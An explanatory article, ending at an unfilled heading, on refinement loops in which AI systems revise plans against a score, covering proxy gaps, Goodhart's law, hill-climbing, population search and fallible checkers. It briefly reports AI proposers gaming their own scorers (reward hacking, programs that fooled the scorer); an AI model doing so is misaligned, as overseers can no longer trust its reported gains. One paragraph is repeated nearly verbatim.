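# Iterative self-refinement of plans: when raising a score improves the plan and when it overfits the score

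## Plans, scores and outcomes: how a refinement loop works

In iterative self-refinement, an AI system repeatedly revises a plan to improve it. The system writes a plan, an evaluator scores or criticises it, the system writes a new version, and the cycle repeats until time runs out or the score stops rising. This kind of procedure is called a *refinement loop*. Spacecraft schedulers worked this way by 2000. By 2023 language models were criticising and rewriting their own drafts, and since March 2026 programmers have left coding agents running overnight to improve software by the same method.

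People care about the outcome when somebody carries out a plan, but a refinement loop has to select revisions before then. It therefore uses a score that a program, a test set, a simulator or another model can produce in advance. When the score rises, the plan may well have improved, but the rise may also come from a lucky measurement or from a revision that fits some weakness in the scoring.

Here, a plan is any description of what to do that is definite enough to carry out. The strictest version comes from symbolic planning, the branch of AI in which a program reasons over explicit facts and actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it starts) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). *Planning through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG* (Gerevini, Saetti and Serina, 2011) calls a plan valid when the initial situation or an earlier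 action supplies every precondition and no two actions clash. But *Using Generic Preferences to Incrementally Improve Plan Quality* (Rabideau, Engelhardt and Chien, 2000) points out that a robot's plan can contain any number of needless movements and still reach its goal, so a planner also needs some way to grade the plans that work. Outside symbolic planning, a plan can also be a delivery schedule or a training script, the program that specifies how a computer will train a language model.

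### The four parts of the loop

A refinement loop has a proposer, which writes plans, and an evaluator, which scores or criticises them. An acceptance rule decides whether a revision replaces the current plan, and a stopping rule ends the run. In outline:

```
p = propose(task)                     # proposer writes a first plan
m = M(p)                              # evaluator scores it
history = [(p, m)]

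while not stop(history):              # stopping rule
    q = propose(task, p, history)     # proposer revises the current plan
    s = M(q)                          # evaluator scores the revision
    if accept(s, m):                  # acceptance rule
        p, m = q, s
    history.append((q, s))

return p
```

The simplest acceptance rule is hill-climbing, which keeps the revision only if s is better than m. Hill-climbing can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no single allowed revision improves although a better plan exists, so many planners use a looser rule. LPG, the planner that Gerevini and colleagues built, picks one fault in an unfinished plan, such as an action whose precondition nothing supplies. It then considers every one-step change that would fix the fault, either adding an action that supplies the missing fact or deleting the action that needs it. If some change leaves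 the plan no worse by LPG's estimate, LPG makes it. If none does, LPG makes a random change with a probability that the user sets, and otherwise the least damaging one. The search ends when the plan is valid, or restarts after a fixed number of steps, up to a limit on restarts. LPG therefore chooses changes using a rough estimate of quality but decides when to stop using an exact test of validity, and other loops can also use different evaluators for these two jobs.

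### Score, outcome and proxy gap

Take a depot that sends out a van with 40 parcels, each with a promised delivery time. A planner revises the round: the order of the stops, the streets between them, the minutes allowed at each door. A map program predicts the arrival times, and the number of parcels that it predicts will arrive on time is the score, M(p). The outcome, U(p), is the number that customers receive on time. Traffic differs from day to day, so U(p) here means the average over the days on which the van might drive the round. The proxy gap is the amount by which the score overstates the outcome:

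g(p) = M(p) − U(p)

With invented figures, three successive rounds might look like this.

| Round | Score M(p) | Outcome U(p) | Proxy gap g(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| B | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| C | 38 | 30 | 8 |

A hill-climbing planner accepts both revisions. The move from A to B gets four more parcels to customers on time, and the move from B to C loses three of them. For any revision from p to q, rearranging the definition gives

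U(q) − U(p) = [M(q) − M(p)] − [g(q) − g(p)]

so the outcome improves exactly when the score rises by more than the gap widens. The size of the gap matters less than one might expect. A map program that always predicts four parcels too many would be a poor guide to tomorrow's deliveries and a perfect guide to which round is better.

Other writers draw the same distinction in different terms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a decision-maker who has a true goal G but doesn't know enough to act on it, and so acts on a proxy M. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, contrasts the evaluator with a "true quality" that nobody can compute in practice, and treats the evaluator as part of the system because reported gains depend on it. Akhbari also separates two problems that people often confuse. A system may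 rarely propose anything good, or it may propose good things and score them badly, and a better proposer fixes only the first problem.

With parcels, the subtraction is easy because the score and the outcome count the same objects. In most loops they measure different things, and putting them on a common scale takes substantial work.

### Three loops in practice

ASPEN, a planning and scheduling system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, alternates between repairing a plan and improving it. A conflict is a breach of a constraint, such as activities that together draw more power than the spacecraft has. ASPEN removes conflicts one at a time by moving, adding or deleting an activity. Once no conflicts remain, it scores the plan against users' preferences, such as more observations, a fuller battery or an earlier finish. Each preference maps one feature of the plan to a number between 0 and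 1, and the plan's score, M(p), is the weighted average of these numbers. ASPEN then picks a low-scoring preference, a routine that Rabideau and colleagues call an improvement expert lists changes that should raise it, and ASPEN makes one of them. The change can hurt other preferences and lower the overall score, but ASPEN continues from the new plan anyway. It saves the best plan found so far and returns it after reaching a perfect score or a time limit.

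*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single language model for every role. The model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback has to be specific and actionable. For example, if a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one, the model points to the slow loop and recommends the formula N(N+1)/2. Each rewriting prompt also contains the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The cycle ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop or after a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments. The basic algorithm has no rule for rejecting a rewrite, so each one replaces the draft before it, and the last is the output even if an earlier draft was better. For tasks in which several qualities compete, such as inventing acronyms, the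 model also produces numerical scores to help choose among drafts.

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, applied the loop to the training of a small language model. The system has three main files. A person writes the instructions in program.md, and a coding agent edits train.py, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training procedure. The third file, prepare.py, prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text kept out of its training, so lower is better. The agent keeps an edit if it improves the score, discards it otherwise, and then tries another, running about twelve experiments an hour.

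*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) credits that nickname to the analyst Janakiram MSV, who reduced the design to one file that the agent may change, one objectively testable metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Later users spelled out the rules. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explicitly forbid changing the time budget, the data loader or the scoring function. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), where a higher score m is better, an edit Δ to the current program c stays only if m(c + Δ) > m(c), and a run that crashes counts as a rejection. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) stops the loop at a fixed budget or after about 15 experiments without improvement, and tells the agent to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions.

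Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that also tune models by repeated experiment. Karpathy replied, Kahn reports, that the new part is the proposer, a language model that can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. Both sides are partly right. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* describes its own loop, with the model's architecture fixed, as close to an ordinary search over training settings, except that the agent's proposals need not come from a predefined list.

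Freezing prepare.py protects the score from the agent's edits but doesn't make it a better measure of what people want. By Karpathy's account, the loop finds the best model for one machine in five minutes of training, so anyone who wants a large model trained for weeks is trusting that the same edits will help there too. Kahn quotes him as offering the method for any metric that is efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy "such as training a smaller network". In the second case, the loop optimizes a proxy for a metric that is itself a proxy for what people want.

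### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The move from round B to round C is an example of the strong form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

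Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four variants. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for the proxy also selects for its error. The map program's predictions of on-time parcels can be a few too high or too low, and the top-ranked rounds tend to be those with predictions that were too high. The winning round is probably a good one, but fewer of its parcels will arrive on time than predicted. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation changes the plan so much that the old relationship between score and outcome no longer holds. The program's estimates are accurate for rounds that allow two minutes at each door, but a planner that keeps cutting time ends up allowing only twenty seconds, and then one slow lift makes the van late for every customer after it.

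*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy changes the relationship that made it useful. For example, the program rates a back street as fast because few vans use it, so the depot sends its whole fleet that way and the street jams, making the rating wrong. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, drivers whose bonus depends on the predicted score log their stops as shorter than they were. Because the program takes its stop times from those logs, predicted punctuality goes up while customers wait as long as before.

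The variants often occur together, but some are easier to mitigate than others. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional kind is unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. It is also fairly mild. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal with the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

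*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to grade answers may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its grades then produces longer answers that are no better. The same paper uses "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates its own proxy. In a refinement loop, the proposer is in the same position as the drivers, and this manipulation is usually called metric gaming or reward hacking.

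### What a rising score can mean

Suppose that the latest revision of the round lifts the score from 33 to 36. The map program draws on recent traffic readings, so scoring one round twice gives slightly different numbers. Its street data also contain mistakes, and those stay the same however often it runs. The score is then a sum,

M(p) = U(p) + b(p) + ε

where b(p) is the lasting error for that particular round, ε is the chance error of that one measurement, and the two together make up the proxy gap. Three extra parcels can come from any of the terms.

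If U(p) rose, customers gain and the loop has worked. If ε rose, the score improved by chance, perhaps because the program scored the new round on readings from a quiet half-hour. Scoring the round again on fresh readings will usually bring the score back down.

A rise in b(p) is harder to catch. The map may show a bridge as open that closed last month, and the revision may send the van across it. Scoring the round again on fresh readings leaves the score close to 36, because every run uses the same map and the plan now fits its error. Askarbekuly and colleagues ask whether coding agents optimise the developer's intent or the literal number; a log of rising scores looks the same in either case. A single revision can also gain one parcel from a better order of stops, one from luck and one from using the closed bridge.

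The usual remedy is a held-out evaluation, a measurement kept out of the refinement loop. It can miss errors that come from anything it shares with the scorer. Scoring the plan on a new day's traffic readings with the same map shows whether the original score was partly luck, but not that the map is wrong about the bridge. The depot's record of when customers received their parcels reveals both problems, but the depot has to drive the round to get it.

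## Getting stuck: local optima, and whether revising beats starting again

Suppose the depot also has to choose between a van and a cargo bicycle, and between setting out at peak hours and setting out early. The four possible plans have these scores out of 100 (again invented):

| | Peak hours | Early |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 60 | 55 |
| Bicycle | 50 | 80 |

The bicycle can cut through the pedestrian streets, but only before the shoppers arrive. Starting early doesn't help the van, because its unloading bays open at nine. A hill-climbing planner that changes one choice at a time starts with the van at peak hours, which scores 60. Changing only the vehicle or only the start time lowers the score, to 55 in one case and 50 in the other, so the planner keeps its original plan. It never reaches the early bicycle plan, which scores 80, because that requires both changes.

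The van at peak hours is a local optimum only because the planner can change just one choice at a time. A planner that can change both choices at once can reach the early bicycle in one step. But allowing larger steps greatly increases the number of revisions to try. A plan with 20 yes-or-no choices has 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes. With no limit on the size of a revision, it has 1,048,575 possible revisions.

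Hill-climbing can also stop on a plateau, a group of neighbouring plans with the same score. If the score counts parcels, swapping two stops will often leave it at 36. A planner that accepts only strict improvements rejects every such swap, even when two swaps in a row would bring the count to 37. Accepting ties lets the planner move across the plateau, but it may keep returning to the same plans.

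A language model can revise a plan in any way, including rewriting all of it, so in principle it can get from any plan to any other in one step. In practice it tends to stay close to what it has just read. Smith (2026) observes in *The Little Scientist* that a model with a context full of one approach is more likely to produce more of the same. Whether it escapes a local optimum therefore depends on how likely each proposal is to beat the current plan and how many proposals it makes. If one proposal in 200 beats the current plan, a loop that stops after 15 failures will usually end without an improvement, while one that keeps sampling will usually find one.

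### Hill-climbing in symbolic planning

The best-understood case is FF, a symbolic planner that outperformed every other fully automatic system at a competition in 2000 using a modified form of hill-climbing. According to *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011), FF builds a plan from the first action onward, and each revision adds actions to the end. The score estimates how many more actions the plan needs, so lower is better and zero means the plan reaches the goal.

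FF gets the estimate by solving an easier problem, the *delete relaxation*, in which no action ever makes a fact false. A van that drives from A to B then counts as being in both places. Suppose the van and one parcel are at A, another parcel is at B, and the parcels must swap places. A real plan takes six actions: load, drive, unload, load, drive back, unload. The relaxed plan takes five, because the van still counts as being at A and doesn't need to drive back. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. FF therefore uses a relaxed plan it can find quickly, which may not be the shortest, and counts its actions.

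Even this tiny problem has a plateau. Loading the first parcel lowers the estimate from five to four. Driving to B leaves it at four, since the relaxed plan now has to include the drive back. Unloading at B lowers it to three. A strict hill-climber would stop at A with the parcel on board, because the drive to B is necessary but doesn't improve the score.

FF gets past this with *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current position, it tries every one-action continuation, then every two-action continuation, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly better estimate. It adds those actions to the plan and repeats the search from there. In effect, it allows larger and larger revisions until one works. But it never takes back an action, so it can reach a dead end, from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that enforced hill-climbing always succeeds on problems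 without dead ends. When it fails, FF discards the plan and runs a slower search that keeps all its alternatives available.

*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) explains why such a simple method worked so well. It studies how an idealised score, the length of the shortest relaxed plan, changes from position to position in 30 standard planning domains (families of problems such as parcel delivery or block stacking). Hoffmann calls a position an exit if one action from it can improve the score. A plateau is a *bench* if the planner can reach an exit without the score changing on the way, and a *local minimum* if it can't. The exit distance is the number of actions to the nearest exit.

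Thirteen of the 30 domains have no local minima. In four more, the exit distance from a local minimum stays under a fixed bound regardless of problem size. In 12 of these 17 domains, the exit distance from benches is bounded too. Enforced hill-climbing with the idealised score runs in polynomial time on those 12, because it never has to search more than a constant number of actions ahead. Hoffmann and Nebel developed FF on eight of the 30 domains, so its success on them is weak evidence about other kinds of problem. Still, the analysis explains the success by a checkable property of the problems, the distance to the next improvement.

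Hoffmann's analysis of block stacking comes closest to the van and the bicycle. Researchers use two versions of the problem, one in which a robot arm picks up a block and puts it down as separate actions, and one in which a single action moves a block from one place to another. The version with the arm has local minima with exits arbitrarily far away, while the other has no local minima. Suppose the arm is holding block C, block B sits on A, and the goal is to have B on the table with C on top of it. The arm has to put C down first. But the relaxed plan stacks C on B immediately, since B's top still counts as free afterwards, and needs only three actions. Putting C down raises the estimate to four, so the correct first move looks worse. FF is much faster on the version without the arm, although Hoffmann points out that plans in that version are also half as long.

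### Restarts, annealing and populations

When larger revisions take too much computation, a planner can start again from a different plan. In the table of vans and bicycles, a planner that always makes the best single change reaches 80 from three of the four starting plans and gets stuck only if it starts at 60. With random starts, the chance of missing the best plan is one in four after one run and one in 64 after three. Restarts help this much only if good starting points are common and the runs fail for different reasons. Hoffmann and Nebel tried random restarts in FF with many kinds of randomisation, and found no problem on which one restart did significantly better than the last. They concluded that the hard problems had too many dead ends for random choices to avoid.

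Simulated annealing revises a single plan but sometimes accepts a revision that scores lower. It accepts a drop of d points with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At a temperature of 10, the planner accepts the step from 60 down to 55 about 61% of the time, and the early bicycle is then one change away. At a temperature of 1, it accepts that step less than 1% of the time. The planner therefore explores early in the run and behaves like a hill-climber by the end. LPG's occasional random repairs, described earlier, serve the same purpose.

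A population-based search keeps many plans at once and builds new ones from parts of several. A hill-climber whose current plan scores 60 would discard both the early van, which scores 55, and the peak-hour bicycle, which scores 50. A population-based search can keep both and combine the vehicle from one with the hour from the other, which gives a plan that scores 80.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a system that builds a population of this kind around a language model. It divides the population into four islands and runs for up to ten generations. In each generation, every island holds five conversations of four turns. About one conversation in six starts with no parent plans. The rest start with up to five, which the system draws at random, favouring higher scores. A program scores the parents and lists the constraints they break.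 The model, prompted as a critic, analyses those faults. Then, prompted as an author, it writes one new plan, which it criticises and rewrites on the following turns. A run therefore produces at most 4 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 800 candidate plans.

After each generation, an island copies its five best plans to the next island. Every third generation, the system clears the two islands with the lowest average scores and refills them from the best plans overall, asking the model to choose plans that differ substantially from one another.

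Lee and colleagues tested Mind Evolution on three planning benchmarks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model far behind current ones. In TravelPlanner, the model has to plan a trip that fits a budget, the traveller's tastes and some common-sense rules. In the other two, it has to plan a route between cities with limited flights and a day of meetings across a town. In the best-of-N baseline, the model wrote up to 800 independent plans, stopping if one passed. In the sequential baseline, it wrote ten drafts and revised each up to 80 times, with the same critic and feedback as Mind Evolution.

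| Problems solved | One pass | Best-of-N | Sequential revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Trip Planning | 20.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% |
| Meeting Planning | 20.8% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 85.0% |

Mind Evolution was also the cheapest of the three search methods on TravelPlanner, at $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.47 for best-of-N and $2.75 for sequential revision, which used more than 35 million prompt tokens per problem. These figures are strong evidence because a program checked the constraints and there were many test problems. Sequential revision had the same feedback as Mind Evolution, but on two of the three tasks, revising a draft 80 times still did worse than writing new drafts with best-of-N.

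Some of TravelPlanner's rules, such as not visiting a restaurant twice, are not stated in the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that best-of-N did badly there because it never saw the feedback that reveals those rules. If so, part of the 40-point gap exists because the other method had information that best-of-N lacked.

### Revising and sampling at equal cost

A loop with a fixed budget can run a few long searches or many short ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each method on each task, and worked out which split of the budget would have scored best. They found no split that was best in general. On one scheduling task, with a tenth of the full budget, the method EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The number of runs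 also changed how the methods ranked. On a data-transfer task, EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each had 40. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best split without trying many of them.

Shortening each of many searches to a single plan gives best-of-N, where every plan is a fresh start. Researchers usually compare evolution with best-of-N by giving both the same number of candidates. In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how much this favours evolution. A prompt for a revision has to contain the current program and usually several earlier ones, while a prompt for a fresh sample contains only the task. In their runs, a revision therefore used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and a fresh sample 4,000 to 6,000. Best-of-N can make about six attempts with the tokens used for one revision.

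When Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling at equal token counts and removed programs that had fooled the scorer, evolution's lead was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairings of method and task, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. The other three pairings, with leads of 23% to 28%, all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues think this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Their comparison somewhat understates evolution's advantage because it ends when their 8,000 samples run out, when the evolutionary runs were still improving and sampling had nearly stopped.

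Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A simple sequential method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without error, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change if the tests were repeated. Another result is less likely to be luck. On an inequality problem where a lower bound is better, earlier searches had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. As with the blocks, changing the range of solutions the search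 could express helped more than changing the search method.

Plain hill-climbing has still worked well on some problems. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) repeatedly asked a model for 64 or 512 separate edits of the best program so far, and kept the best edit if it scored at least as well. They used no population or annealing. With the same number of model outputs, their method beat repeated edits of the original program on two problems and tied on a third. It also set a record among published methods, in under five hours, for packing 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius. The method resembles enforced hill-climbing because it searches widely around one plan before moving to another. With hundreds of proposals a round, it is likely to find even a rare improvement.

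Circle packing also shows that whether revising beats starting again depends on the purpose. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling reached a total radius of 2.632 and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. This difference of under 0.2% decides who holds a record, but a depot manager would not notice it.

All of these loops had a program to score their work. Revision does worse when the model has only its own judgment to rely on. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with simply answering the question several times and taking the most common answer. It used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and questions from mathematics tests. When both approaches used the same number of tokens, the prompting method was not reliably better in any of 36 comparisons and was reliably worse in ten. Self-Refine, the draft-and-rewrite loop of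 Madaan and colleagues, was among the methods that still lost with the largest model. Mirzaei did not test frontier models, which may judge their own work better.

### The Little Scientist

Smith's study is the most detailed attempt to find out which parts of a loop are worth including. The task was to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Smith first built an agent that followed the scientific method. In each round it had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference between prediction and result. This seemed to be good evidence for the method, because the agent's algorithm outperformed STREME, a standard tool, on 132 proteins, with an average accuracy of 0.842 against 0.803 (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing).

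Smith then tested ten versions of the agent, or arms, that kept or removed different pieces. Each arm had ten runs of 15 scored attempts. Smith preregistered the experiment, which means fixing the main measures and predictions before collecting data, and logged every later change with a date. For comparison, Smith collected two pools of single attempts with no loop, one from the full agent's prompt and one from a prompt without the scientific apparatus. Each arm had to beat the score that the best of 15 such attempts would reach on average, which was about 0.846 in both pools.

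Seven of the ten arms failed to beat the pool that used the simpler prompt. The full scientific agent averaged 0.794, well below that pool, and used about 111 million tokens a run, while 15 fresh attempts used about 15 million. Smith had predicted that removing parts could not help, but it did. The best search score came from the arm with the shortest prompt, which contained the problem, the scoring interface, the baseline program and the last attempt. That arm averaged 0.890 and used about 7 million tokens a run.

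This result supports very simple iteration, but Smith added the minimal arm after the study had begun and never drew a pool of single attempts from the minimal prompt. Some of the minimal arm's lead may therefore come from a better prompt rather than from the loop.

The lead also disappeared on a held-out benchmark of 53 proteins. The best program from any of the arms scored 0.8774 there and came from the full scientific agent, which had done badly on the search score. The best single attempt scored 0.8757, and the minimal arm's best program scored 0.8740. Smith treats the three as equal. The best single attempt had a search score of only 0.802, so nobody choosing by that score would have picked it.

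A loop can make a program worse while raising its search score. Smith took programs from the start, middle and end of the run that reached the highest search score of any arm, and tested them on the held-out benchmark. They scored 0.816, 0.844 and 0.699, respectively. The first half of the run improved the program, but the second half left it worse than at the start. During that second half, the proxy gap described in the previous section widened faster than the search score rose.

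Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and recombine what they learned in training. The study offers limited support for this broad claim, because it has one author, tested one model (GLM-4.7) on one task, and had too few runs to distinguish most of the arms from one another. The comparison with fresh attempts is better supported, and it agrees with what Oved and colleagues found on most of their tasks.

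### When revision pays

The results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a plan has to meet ten constraints, and a model meets each one with probability one half, independently of the others. If the evaluator reports only pass or fail, nearly every draft gets the same score, so hill-climbing has no score differences to follow. The planner might as well write fresh drafts, and will need 1,024 on average to get one that passes.

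If the score counts the constraints that a plan meets, the planner can start from a draft that meets five, redo one randomly chosen part at a time, and keep each change unless the count falls. This takes about 46 revisions on average. If the evaluator also names the broken constraints, the planner redoes only those parts and needs about ten. The calculation assumes that fixing one part never breaks another, which isn't true in the van and bicycle example. Where the assumption holds, partial credit reduces the number of revisions needed, and naming the broken constraints reduces it further.

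Experiments with Mind Evolution are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues removed the critic, the written feedback and two other components, so that the population evolved by score alone. This version solved 46.1% of the TravelPlanner problems, fewer than best-of-N. Restoring the critic raised the figure to 71.1%, adding task-specific questions for the critic raised it to 76.1%, and adding written feedback from the evaluator raised it to 91.1%. Smith's results on feedback are more mixed. With the simpler prompt, agents that saw results for each protein averaged 0.861, against 0.823 for agents that saw one overall number. With the full scientific apparatus, the agents that saw only the overall number did slightly better.

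Feedback helps a model only if the model can act on it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five attempts at repairing a program, with the model shown each error message, against five independent attempts. Repair did as well or better for the three stronger of the four models. The weakest model did better with independent attempts because it understood little of its error messages.

Repair did as well as fresh attempts, or better, for the three stronger of the four models. The weakest model did better with fresh attempts because it understood its errors poorly.

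On some tasks, evolving designs works far better than sampling fresh ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) used evolution to decide what a learning agent observes and how it is rewarded. On two grid-world tasks, the evolved designs succeeded 97% and 76% of the time, while 30 independent designs averaged 2.1% and 0.8%, and even the best of the 30 did far worse than the evolved ones. Thirty is a small sample next to the 8,000 that Oved and colleagues drew, but a gap this large suggests good designs were very rare among the model's first attempts.

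A loop also needs proposals that differ from one another. On the hardest Trip Planning problems, Mind Evolution solved 87.5% with its population split into four islands and 77.4% with a single population of the same total size. Beck and colleagues tried many ways to encourage diversity and needed none of them, probably because several hundred draws a round provided enough variety. However, for AIRA2, an AI research agent, the gains from parallel sampling levelled off when the workers did not share results.

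Fresh samples take little compute, so a planner can start with them and watch how the best score changes as the number of samples doubles. In the token-matched experiments of Oved and colleagues, the last doubling improved the best score by 3.6% on the data-transfer task and did not improve it on circle packing. Once doubling adds little, the remaining budget is better spent on revising the best plans so far, provided that the evaluator scores nearly good plans higher than bad ones.

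## Loops guided by a plan checker, and loops in which the planner checks itself

In symbolic planning, a program called a validator can determine whether a plan works by simulating it before anyone carries it out. Researchers first describe the problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), listing the available actions with their preconditions and effects, the initial facts, and the facts that make up the goal. The best-known validator is VAL, which the International Planning Competition has used to check entries.

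Most plans outside such competitions have no validator. Without one, a loop can prompt the language model that wrote the plan to check it, and researchers disagreed for several years about whether this helps.

### How a validator steps through a plan

VAL begins with the starting facts and checks the plan's actions in order. If every precondition of an action holds, VAL applies the action's effects and moves to the next one. If a precondition fails, it rejects the plan. After the last action, it tests whether every goal fact holds.

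Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, print a good example from Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem with a robot arm. Block 5 sits on 2, which sits on 1, which sits on 4, and block 3 stands alone on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. On its third attempt, a language model wrote this plan:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
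|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift 5 off 2 | 5 is on 2, 5 is clear, arm is empty | All hold |
| 2 | Put 5 on the table | Arm holds 5 | Holds |
| 3 | Lift 2 off 1 | 2 is on 1, 2 is clear, arm is empty | All hold |
| 4 | Stack 2 on 5 | Arm holds 2, 5 is clear | All hold |
| 5 | Pick up 3 from the table | 3 is on the table, 3 is clear, arm is empty | All hold |
| 6 | Stack 3 on 2 | Arm holds 3, 2 is clear | All hold |
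| 7 | Pick up 1 from the table | 1 is on the table, 1 is clear, arm is empty | Fails: 1 is on 4 |
| 8 | Stack 1 on 4 | Not reached | |

The plan is invalid, although the blocks reach the goal after step 6. The model only had to delete the last two lines. Instead, it changed step 7 to lift block 1 off block 4, and then put block 1 back. The revised plan is valid but includes two unnecessary actions.

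VAL is a sound checker, which means that it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the written description. If the PDDL file lists a closed bridge as open, however, VAL will pass a delivery round that crosses it. VAL can also guide revision. It reports the first action that can't run and the preconditions that fail, or, if the whole plan runs without reaching the goal, the missing goal facts.

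### What a fallible checker can achieve

Suppose a loop asks for new plans until its checker accepts one. Let p be the chance that a proposal is right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right plan, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On each try, the loop accepts a right plan with probability pt and a wrong plan with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it tries again, with probability

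r = 1 − pt − (1 − p)f

The chance of stopping at a right plan on the first try is pt, on the second r × pt, on the third r² × pt, and so on. With unlimited tries, these add up to

pt / (1 − r) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a planner is right 40% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right plans. If the checker also accepts 10% of wrong plans, the loop ends with a right plan 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 86% of the time. If it accepts 50% of wrong plans, that falls to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30) = 55%. The loop with the worse checker also finishes sooner, after 1.5 tries on average instead of 2.4, so finishing quickly doesn't show that the plan is good.

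The formula is easier to read as odds. A planner that is right 40% of the time has odds of 2 to 3, and the loop multiplies those odds by t/f. If f equals t, the checker's verdict carries no information, and the loop does no better than the first guess. If f is greater than t, the loop does worse. With a sound checker, f is zero, so every accepted plan is right and the remaining problem is finding one in time.

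More computation can't raise this ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling on short programming exercises. Programs were accepted if they passed the exercise's ordinary tests, and counted as correct if they also passed a much larger hidden set. Weaker models had a larger share of incorrect programs among those accepted, as the formula predicts when p falls. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

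The derivation assumes that tries are independent and that p, t and f are the same for every try on every problem. Real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose the planner has an 80% chance of producing a correct plan on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 40%. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the loop gets 97% of the easy problems right, but on a hard problem it continues until the checker accepts a wrong plan. Overall accuracy is 49%, compared with 86% when every problem is equally hard.

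Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones, and the proportion of false acceptances rose. Extra attempts can therefore do harm even when they are free. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The proportion of false acceptances rose steeply for some models and gently for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

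Feedback breaks the independence assumption in another way, because p then changes from try to try. With a sound checker and chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ on n successive tries, the loop succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Feedback that identifies a real fault should raise the chance that a later version of the plan is correct, but a false objection can lower it, because the model may rewrite a part that was already right.

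### The dispute over self-critique

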